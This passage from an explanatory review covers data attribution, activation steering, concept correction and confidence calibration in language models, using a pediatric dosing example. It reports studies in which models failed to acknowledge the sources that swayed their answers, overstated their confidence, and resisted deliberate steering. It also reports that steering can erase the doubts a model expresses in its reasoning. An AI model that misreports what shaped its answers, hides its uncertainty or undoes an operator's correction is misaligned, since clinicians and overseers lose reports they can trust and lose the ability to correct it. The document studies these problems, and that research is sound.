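Retraining supports part of this. On a separate set of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and trained the model again. With the largest removals, accuracy fell by 8% when TRAK's original ranking chose the documents and by 40% when the odds-based one did. Both changes together improved EK-FAC's ranking, increasing the drop from 30% to 46%, though averaging only the top tokens made little difference here. The benchmark covers fine-tuning and one-token answers, so it is not yet known whether the gains carry over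 to long answers and facts that appear thousands of times in pretraining text.

Which method works best also depends on the kind of influence being traced. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train one copy of a model towards an output and another away from it, then rank training samples by how much their penalty differs between the copies. To check the rankings, they gave the original model one training step on the top-ranked samples and measured how much the probability of the output changed. In a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, BM25's single top sample had the largest effect. In a model trained on literature, where style matters more, their method's top 20 samples had over four times the effect of BM25's top 20. Retraining without the top samples also favoured their method, but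 that test used only four generated sentences.

### PRISM: building attribution into the model

In *Prototype Language Models* (July 2026), Ley, Nguyen and colleagues try to make influence easier to compute by changing the model to a design called PRISM. Three of the four authors, including Guide Labs' chief executive, Adebayo, list the company as an affiliation, and the work began during Ley's internship there. The paper is therefore not independent evidence for Guide Labs' approach.

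PRISM keeps the usual main layers and adds a bank of prototypes after them. A prototype is a list of numbers, the same length as the hidden state, that training places close to a cluster of similar positions in the training text. The largest models have 16,384. At each position, the model measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state *h* and every prototype *pᵢ*, and keeps the *k* highest values that are above zero as activations *aᵢ*. In the largest models *k* is 32. The hidden state and the logit then divide up much as they do in Steerling-8B:

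h = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ + r

ℓ_y = Σᵢ aᵢ (pᵢ · W_y) + r · W_y

Here *r* is the residual. In a model trained on children's stories, the text "it can be fixed with a little" activates one prototype that favours "bit", another that favours "help" and "work", and a third that favours "love" and "care". An auditor can see how much each prototype adds to each word and look up the training passages closest to that prototype.

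Unlike Steerling-8B's known concepts, which start with labels, PRISM's prototypes start with clusters that a language model names afterwards. Two losses create these clusters. One pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in the current batch of text, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. In the children's story model, training with these losses raised the prototypes' average similarity to real hidden states from 0.179 to 0.987, while the loss for predicting text rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well, with a best similarity of 0.473.

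### How much faster, and at what

Ley and colleagues apply the influence formula only to the prototypes. A training position affects only the prototypes it activates, so a short record of those prototypes, their activations and the next token can replace its full gradient. Clustering also makes *H* easier to approximate, because each prototype's curvature depends less on the others.

Ley and colleagues found that, with these records stored in advance, PRISM's scoring was 470 times faster than EK-FAC on a model with 124 million weights trained on children's stories. Without the stored records, it was only twice as fast. The larger speedup therefore benefits people who ask many questions about the same model, since the software must first process the whole training corpus to make the records.

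The faster scores also keep the main layers fixed, so they estimate only how a document would affect the output by moving the prototypes. If the main layers learned to treat a four-year-old as an adult, the scores could miss the documents responsible. The stored records preserved roughly 80% of the top 5% of documents from PRISM's own slower calculation. PRISM's rankings also overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, but Ley and colleagues acknowledge that EK-FAC is itself an estimate. They leave tests against retraining to future work, so the evidence so far shows that PRISM's attribution is fast, but not that it finds the right documents.

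Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models that had the same main layers and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average training penalty, so lower is better.

| Training text | Weights | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
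| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.2% | 42.9% | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.2% | 44.9% | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.4% | 45.2% | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.9% | 49.0% | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.7% | 47.3% | 15.5 | 17.9 |

The abstract's claim that PRISM matches ordinary models or comes within 2.5 percentage points holds for these tests. But PRISM was worse at predicting text in every comparison, and on Nemotron-CC it needed 50 billion tokens to reach the accuracy the ordinary model had after 10 billion. The tie on FineWeb-Edu came from a later run with more prototypes and fewer active at a time, so it may be due more to better settings than to larger size.

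### Removing a behaviour by suppressing prototypes

Because each prototype adds to the logits separately, a developer can reduce the influence of chosen prototypes while the model is in use. Ley and colleagues used keywords to find 86 prototypes associated with sexual content, about 0.5% of the total. They subtracted five times these prototypes' contributions from the logits, which more than cancels them. Over 50,000 pairs of generated texts, the average rating a language model gave for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2. Text quality stayed at about 1.0 out of 2.

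This is good evidence that the prototypes control the behaviour. Ley and colleagues further claim that suppression effectively removes the impact of the associated training data. This does not follow, because the same documents also shaped the main layers and the other prototypes. Only a comparison with a model trained without those documents could show how much of their impact suppression removes.

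Adjusting prototypes can also correct answers. Ley and colleagues trained a small controller to raise or lower the active prototypes on four multiple-choice tests, and average accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points. On a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the controller lowered a prototype for colour and light and raised others for electricity and heat. The answer changed from "white light" to "heat", and the training passages nearest the raised prototypes explained how a filament wastes energy as heat. These passages make the correction easier to check, though they don't prove that the model learned the fact from them.

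### Sources supplied in the prompt

Many assistants search for documents before they answer and cite what they find. These citations identify documents added to the prompt, so they do not trace the answer to training data. They can also mislead readers about where the answer came from, because the model may cite a source that it did not follow, or one that supports an answer it would have given anyway.

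In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's answer depends on a source by removing the source. They ask a question once with the source present, then four times without it. They count the source as influential if the model gives the source's answer when the source is present and at most once in the four attempts without it. They count it as non-influential if the model gives that answer at least three times without the source, or doesn't give it when the source is present. They leave out the cases in between.

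In one test, eleven leading models were told to name whatever their answer relied on, and each question came with a user's suggestion. When the suggestion influenced the answer, nine models acknowledged it only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of case, was (55% + 77%) / 2, or 66%. That was the best result among the eleven, and chance is 50%.

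Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy by training four open models on the models' own responses, after correcting only the final line about sources to match the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 49–80% to 85–90%. The training examples need to be varied, however, because a model trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting other kinds of source.

The removal test can miss a source the model used. If the model would give 240 milligrams with or without the hospital's guideline, the test counts the guideline as non-influential, even if the model read the dose from it. This may not matter much for a safety check, since the nurse mainly needs to know whether the answer would stay the same if the guideline were missing or faulty.

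A hospital can run this test through a vendor's interface by asking for the child's dose several times with the guideline and several times without it. If the assistant gives 1,000 milligrams either way, the guideline is not affecting the dose, even if the assistant cites it. The hospital can also change the guideline to 10 milligrams per kilogram in a test copy and check whether the answer falls to 160 milligrams.

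## Steering a model by editing its concepts

Suppose an auditor has traced the 1,000-milligram answer to a concept called "adult dosing". The hospital will then want to turn that concept down and see whether this corrects the dose. Editing a running model in this way is called steering, and suppressing prototypes in PRISM was another example. Ordinary models can be steered too, not just models designed for it. But in the broadest comparison so far, every steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also did more damage elsewhere.

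### What counts as control

An edit gives control if it changes the intended behaviour by a predictable amount and changes little else. Let x_j(α) be the model's average score on behaviour *j* at steering strength α, where α = 0 means no steering. Four measures follow from this definition of control.

- *Success* is the gain in the intended behaviour, x_target(α) − x_target(0). For the hospital, this could be the rise in the share of children's doses that are right.
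- *Side effects* are losses elsewhere. For each other behaviour, the loss is (x_j(0) − x_j(α)) / s_j, where s_j is the length of the scoring scale.
- *Fluency* is whether the text still reads well. A loss of fluency is a side effect too, but researchers usually score it separately because strong steering can reduce the output to repetition.
- *Persistence* is how much of the success remains after several paragraphs or turns of conversation.

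An average over many side effects can hide an important one. If steering cuts accuracy on adult doses from 95% to 85% and leaves nine other behaviours unchanged, the average loss is only one percentage point.

Many studies combine several scores with a harmonic mean, which punishes a low score on any of them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, have a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (*C*), relevance to the user's instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*):

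overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A fluent essay on dosing that ignores the question therefore scores zero. The score covers only the response, so it doesn't measure whether steering has made the model worse at arithmetic.

### How steering differs from other corrections

A prompt adds text to the model's input but does not control how the model uses it. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, which affects every later answer. Fact editing also changes weights, but aims to alter the answer to a single question, such as the maximum daily dose of one drug. It is poorly suited to correcting a general tendency to ignore a patient's age. Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights, and an operator can adjust its strength or switch it off at once.

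Nguyen (2026) argues in the Guide Labs post *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that hostile users can override prompts and that fine-tuning one behaviour can silently degrade others. Both objections are fair, but the second also applies to steering.

Steering also needs a rule for when to apply it. Turning down "adult dosing" for every patient could make the doses for adults wrong, so the hospital's software would have to turn it down only for children, or use a method that varies the strength of the steering with the text.

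### Estimating a direction in an ordinary model

Activation steering finds a direction in an ordinary model by comparing examples. In its simplest form, called difference in means, it has four steps:

1. Collect texts that show the desired behaviour, such as answers that take the patient's age into account, and texts that don't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its internal representations at one layer.
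3. Subtract one average from the other: w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).
4. While the model writes, add a multiple of the result at that layer: h′ = h + αw.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and the first set averages (3, 1) and the second (1, 1). Then *w* is (2, 0), and adding half of it turns (1.2, 4) into (2.2, 4). The second number doesn't change because its average is the same in both sets. But if the answers that mention age also tend to be longer, *w* will push the model towards longer answers as well.

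A direction that detects a concept well may be bad at producing it. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. Difference in means and linear probes both separated text with a concept from text without it at a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When used for steering, the same directions had overall scores of only 0.24 out of 2 for difference in means and 0.10 for linear probes. ReFT-r1, which trains a direction for both detection and steering, did nearly as well at detection and scored 0.54 at steering.

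### How Steerling-8B adds and removes a concept

Steerling-8B already has a direction for each concept, the embedding *K_c* that its concept module uses to compute logits. To amplify a concept, Madsen and colleagues scale this embedding to length 1 and call the result *e_c*. They then add it at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onward:

h ← h + γ e_c

Nguyen gives two reasons for using only masked positions. Doing so matches the model's training, and it makes the steering taper off as the model fills in the masks, which protects text quality.

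The same strength γ would affect some concepts far more than others, because some embeddings align more closely with the lists *W_y* that turn hidden states into logits. Madsen and colleagues therefore set the strength by the largest logit shift that the direction can cause:

γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y)

If the target shift τ is 6, a concept whose largest alignment is 2 gets a strength of 3, and one whose largest alignment is 0.5 gets a strength of 12.

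To suppress a concept, they add the direction with a negative strength and also subtract the concept's contribution from the logits. Plain subtraction has an unwanted effect on tokens that point away from the concept, since subtracting a negative number raises their logits. The remedy is a gate called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s · ReLU(e_c · W_v)

With a suppression strength *s* of 3, the logits change as follows:

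| Alignment with the concept | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −6 | −6 |
| −1 | +3 | 0 |

In Madsen and colleagues' example, simply subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The gate doesn't change the logits of such words, but their probabilities still rise somewhat because the probability taken from the suppressed words is redistributed among the others. The gate also doesn't apply to the negative addition in the earlier layers, which could still promote unrelated words.

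### Why the exact sum does not predict the result

If an operator lowers a concept's activation inside the concept module and holds the residual fixed, the attribution predicts the change in the next token's logit exactly. Madsen and colleagues' main steering method instead changes numbers earlier in the network. The remaining layers process the altered numbers, and the concept module then computes new activations for every concept and a new residual. The contributions of the concepts and the residual still add up to the logit, but an operator can't calculate the new contributions from the old ones without running the model.

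The formula for γ has the same limitation, because it counts only the direct effect of a single addition. If steering starts at layer 20 of 32, there are 13 additions. They would shift the peak logit by 13τ if they all reached the output unchanged, but later layers may strengthen or weaken them.

In Madsen and colleagues' first tests, steering worked less well than the design suggests. When they steered the pretrained model towards 72 concepts, about a third never became active at any strength. They attribute this to the lack of added concept directions in pretraining, which made steering an unfamiliar input. In their terms, the intervention failed the validity condition, even though the model used the direction in its calculations.

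They therefore added four short steering phases to mid-training. In these phases, the training program adds a concept's direction at positions where the text expresses that concept, and applies two extra penalties. The first is −log *k_c*, where *k_c* is the concept's activation, so the penalty is 4.6 at an activation of 0.01 and 0.1 at an activation of 0.9. The second is the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to the concept's characteristic words.

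### Steerling-8B's results

Madsen and colleagues rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality, then took the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the prompted version, they put the concept's name and description before the text.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
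| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steered text expressed the concept more strongly than prompted text, but its quality was much worse. Even after mid-training, the steered model's harmonic mean was slightly below that of the prompted pretrained model. The comparison also gave steering an advantage, because neither version had yet been trained to follow instructions.

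Taking the harmonic mean of two averages also inflates the score. If one response scores 2 and 0 and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither response is good. When Madsen and colleagues computed the harmonic mean for each response and then averaged the results, the mid-trained model's score fell from 1.148 to 0.963.

A shorter experiment isolated the effect of the steering phases by keeping the mid-training data the same. Adding the phases raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139. Scores on five standard tests of ability barely changed. Some of the gain in the concept score may come from the penalty that promotes characteristic words, which could teach the model to use the right vocabulary without saying much about the subject.

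Nguyen had earlier tested steering with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. This 16% loss is substantial, although Nguyen takes the figures as confirmation that steering does not seriously sacrifice quality. The test did not include prompting.

Guide Labs left the steering penalties out of post-training, and the interpretability scores it reports for the instruction-following model do not include steering. The results above may therefore not apply to an assistant built on that model, which is the main gap in the evidence for a hospital.

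### Whether other models can be steered without prompts

Wu and colleagues controlled the output of ordinary Gemma models without prompts, so Madsen and colleagues are wrong to write that doing so "is not possible in other existing models". In the same part of their paper, Madsen and colleagues call adding a direction to a model's internal representations "a well-established technique".

Madsen and colleagues make the narrower claim that Steerling-8B is better suited to steering because its directions are part of the model, while other methods have to estimate them. This is plausible, but the inactive concepts show that a built-in direction does not guarantee that steering works. A direct test would estimate directions in Steerling-8B by difference in means and compare them with the built-in ones at equal text quality. The published comparison includes only the unsteered, prompted and steered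 versions.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues compared the approaches under the same conditions. Their average overall scores, out of 2, were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to internal representations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
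| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 did not improve on average. If that pattern continues, prompting may have a bigger lead in today's strongest models. With every method, increasing the steering strength made responses less relevant to the instruction.

Later work has improved on some of these results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score when they used labelled data to choose and name the features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method called PSR to imitate how a prompt changes the model's internal representations. PSR also varies its strength from token to token.

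The all-layer version of PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using eleven measures of side effects that included knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. At its best setting, all-layer PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 11% and 12% of their scales. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect than prompting.

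The result doesn't depend much on how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random weightings for each model, and in over 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both counts. When they favoured weightings that put nearly all the weight on a few measures, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A hospital that cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that suits it better than prompting.

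Yang and colleagues also trained the methods in English and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the smaller model's results on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| All-layer PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
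| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

With most methods, steering still worked in the new languages but had larger side effects. A hospital that tested a correction only in English could miss the damage to answers in Spanish.

In both benchmarks, the model has the unusual task of working an unrelated concept into its answer, which a prompt can simply request. Correcting a dose is different because the model may not recognise its mistake, and prompts had side effects of their own when Kousar and colleagues tried them on dosing questions. It is therefore uncertain whether prompting would also work better on the hospital's problem.

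### Side effects on other behaviour

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others in three open models. They studied 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal. For each behaviour they could steer, they tried five strengths on 96 prompts, and another model rated every response for all 67 behaviours. They then fitted a line to each behaviour's ratings against steering strength.

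Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a reliable side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering along random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007, so the side effects come from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made responses more elaborate or more terse. Other effects were harder to predict. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of concepts that reliably affected each other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

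These reversals undermine the common safety check of measuring the angle between two steering directions and assuming that dissimilar ones won't interfere. The angle from A to B is the same as the angle from B to A, so it can't predict when A's effect on B will have the opposite sign to B's effect on A. In Ong and colleagues' tests, the best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation. A steering direction's dissimilarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that it would leave refusals unchanged. The same caution should apply to Steerling-8B, where two concept embeddings could point in quite different directions and still interact in later layers.

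Ong and colleagues had more success with a forecast that estimates how a direction changes as it passes through the model. In 68–78% of the cases where it predicted a large side effect, it was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. The forecast can help decide what to test first, but it is too unreliable to replace testing.

### Whether the effect lasts

A prompt can lose its influence as a conversation grows. Steering can be applied at every token, but it may also weaken, or its effects may build up until the text breaks down. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept changed over 20-turn conversations. The share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation. It fell from 36% to 10% with a standard method based on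 contrasting examples, which got stuck in repetition. With the paper's new method, it fell from 93% to 80%, ending higher than with the prompt, though the test covered only five concepts.

Training on longer conversations can help steering last. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that scored 0.75 by the tenth turn when trained only on single responses. A version also trained on longer conversations stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

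Some effects last without continuous steering. In one example from *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), editing only the last token of the prompt made a model begin its reply with "Sorry" and go on to refuse. Across the paper's tests, steering only the first part of a response kept most of the control and harmed general ability less than steering all of it. *VERS* (2026) reports that steering at paragraph breaks removed 99–100% of the detectable expressions of doubt from a model's reasoning, and that the effect had not faded by the fiftieth paragraph. This should worry anyone who relies on a model to admit uncertainty.

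Models can occasionally resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. This would be welcome if an attacker had steered the model, but it could also undo a hospital's deliberate correction.

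### When a correct concept makes the answer worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing a wrong concept value with the right one can make a prediction worse in models that combine named concepts with a residual.

The trouble is that such a model learns to use its concepts and residual together, including the concepts' usual errors. Suppose a model computes a dose as

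dose = 1,000 − 760 × child + residual

where "child" should be 1 for the four-year-old. The model wrongly sets it to 0.75, but the residual has learned to make up the difference and contributes −190. The dose is 1,000 − 570 − 190, or 240 milligrams, which is right. If a nurse corrects "child" to 1 and the residual stays the same, the dose falls to 1,000 − 760 − 190, or 50 milligrams. Errors in two concepts can cancel in the same way, so correcting only one of them may do harm even without a residual.

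Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where *R_S* is the average loss after the correction and *R_∅* is the average loss before it. They prove that this harm can be as large as you like even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author of the new paper.

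They then trained models on bird pictures with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, which trains a model to predict well when every concept is correct, correcting all 50 slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. That matters because few people would check all 50 concepts. The harm was usually small. At its worst point, the average loss rose by 0.0054, while correcting every concept lowered it by 0.0019.

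Their remedy adds another penalty to training. The program corrects a random selection of concepts, then one more, and penalises the model if the last correction increases the loss. The new penalty cut the share of orders with a harmful point from 91.2% to 51.4% and the worst average harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

Verghese and colleagues tested classifiers, so their figures do not show how often this happens in Steerling-8B, but the model's design allows it. If the hospital turns down "adult dosing" inside the concept module, it can predict the change in the logits exactly, but the model keeps the residual it computed before the correction. If the hospital steers in earlier layers instead, the model can compute a new residual, but the hospital can no longer predict the change exactly. Either way, the hospital would have to compare the doses for both adults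 and children before and after the change.

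## What it means for a model's confidence to be right

No correction will remove every wrong dose, so the nurse also needs a warning about the errors that remain. The assistant's "95% sure" could fail as a warning if fewer than 95% of answers of that kind are correct, or if the assistant gives much the same figure whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

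Researchers often report two other measures, for which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, give the standard formulas. Let *pᵢ* be the confidence stated for answer *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *n* answers into bands of similar confidence, compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers, and weights each band by its size *n_b*:

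ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose the assistant answers ten questions, states 90% each time and gets seven right. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If it had stated 70% for all ten, the average would be 0.21 and the calibration perfect, but the nurse still wouldn't know which three answers were wrong. If it had instead stated 95% for six of the right answers and 40% for the remaining four answers, which include all three errors, the average would be about 0.09.

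| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% for six, 40% for four | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.93 |

The confidence in the last row is less well calibrated than a flat 70%, but it is much more useful, because a nurse who checks the four doubtful answers will catch every error.

A little algebra explains the Brier scores. If a group of answers all have confidence *p* and a share *q* of them are right, the group's average is

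(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.04 at a stated 90% and zero at 70%. The second term is 0.21 in both cases. For a given set of answers, the only way to reduce the second term is to better separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The expected score is lowest when *p* = *q*, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, so exaggerating or hedging does not improve a model's score on average.

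Poor calibration is easier to fix in a finished model than poor discrimination. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, software can display 70% instead. This relabelling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve discrimination.

### What an average can hide

ECE depends on how researchers choose the bands, and errors inside a band can cancel. Suppose half the answers in the top band have a stated confidence of 90% and all of them are correct, while the other half have a stated confidence of 100% and 90% of them are correct. The band's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so it adds nothing to the ECE, even though the more confident answers are less accurate.

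Calibration errors can also cancel out across different kinds of questions. Suppose the hospital's assistant states 95% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. If it gets 882 of 900 questions about adults right and 68 of 100 questions about children right, it gets 950 right in total. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall but 27 percentage points too high for children. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies which questions the model was tested on.

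The hospital could check for this with a hundred children's questions whose answers it knows. If the true rate were 95%, the observed rate would typically be within about two points of it. A test of this size would therefore easily detect a rate of 68%, but it could not reliably distinguish 95% from 93%.

### Reading confidence from token probabilities

The measure of confidence that takes the least extra computation is the probability that the model already assigns to each token, but vendors of the leading models often don't give access to these probabilities. They are easiest to use for multiple-choice questions, where software can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. These probabilities tend to be too extreme, and a common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number *T* before the softmax. Researchers choose *T* using questions whose answers they know.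 If there are two possible answers and their logits differ by 3, setting *T* = 2 reduces the gap to 1.5 and lowers the preferred answer's probability from 95% to 82%.

Free text is harder because the model assigns a probability to each wording rather than each meaning. Suppose the assistant would answer the nurse with "1,000 mg" 40% of the time, "1 g" 30%, "one gram" 20% and "240 mg" 10%. The first three are the same dose, so the assistant would recommend that dose 90% of the time, even though no single wording has a probability above 40%. The 90% measures how often the assistant would give this dose, which may differ from the chance that the dose is right.

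When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model states it. The last token can then have a probability near 100% even if the reasoning could easily have gone another way. Post-training can also distort the probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, citing earlier work.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

A hospital without access to token probabilities can ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. If the software compares the answers word for word, it will count "1 g" and "one gram" as a disagreement.

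Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers according to meaning. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described its use for detecting errors in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The software samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model judges. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

where *P(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*. The four wordings above have an entropy of 1.28 if each counts as a separate answer. Grouped by meaning, they become two doses with shares of 90% and 10%, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

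Judging whether answers mean the same thing takes extra computation, and the judgement can be wrong. For example, "1,000 mg every four hours" implies a dose of 1,000 mg, but "1,000 mg" doesn't imply an interval, so the two answers go into different groups even if the nurse asked only about the size of the dose.

Farquhar and colleagues intended the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned a wrong fact will repeat it, so its semantic entropy will be low. The child's dose looks like a learned error, as do the stable wrong answers in Wind and colleagues' radiology test.

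### Asking the model for a number

Verbalized confidence takes only a few extra tokens and works through any vendor's interface. It gives one figure for the whole answer, however the model words that answer. For reasoning models, it is often the only practical measure of confidence.

A model's stated confidence can reflect the phrasing of the request or a tendency to write round numbers. On one multiple-choice exam, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so its stated confidence can't be used to rank those answers by how likely they are to be correct.

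*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) questions whether a model's stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. Kumaran had models answer questions and state their confidence, with no hint of what would follow. He then showed each model its own answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". If stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness, it should predict correctness about as well as it predicts this choice.

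Confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher across eight models and several tests, prompts and formats. In the four models that did not reason in writing, numerical confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, while temperature-scaled token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80.

Kumaran recognises that the difference of 0.16 could arise simply because models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. If a model declines whenever its confidence is below 60%, its confidence will predict the choice perfectly, even if it barely predicts whether the answer is correct. So he removed from stated confidence everything that the token probabilities could account for. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness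 no better than chance (median 0.49).

He interprets the remainder as a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of correctness. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because a model's report and its later choice could both draw on the same noisy estimate. The noise would then also predict the choice, even though it is unrelated to correctness. Under either explanation, part of the figure given to the nurse is unrelated to whether the dose is right.

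Stated confidence still gives some information about whether an answer is right. Every model declined more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. In reasoning models, token probabilities no longer had a clear advantage, and stated confidence was better at separating right from wrong answers in four of seven comparisons. What inside a model produces its stated confidence, and whether the model has any special access to its own errors, are separate questions.

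### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant et al., July 2026) has 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some involve imagining physical scenes or doing precise arithmetic. Others ask for an exact word from a well-known book, or for facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 each time. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered each question once, also giving a probability.

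Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models scored worse, although all five answered more than half the questions correctly.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates. To separate the two, the last column of the table gives the score, *q*(1 − *q*), that each would have got by stating its average accuracy, *q*, as its confidence on every question.

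| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with one fixed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

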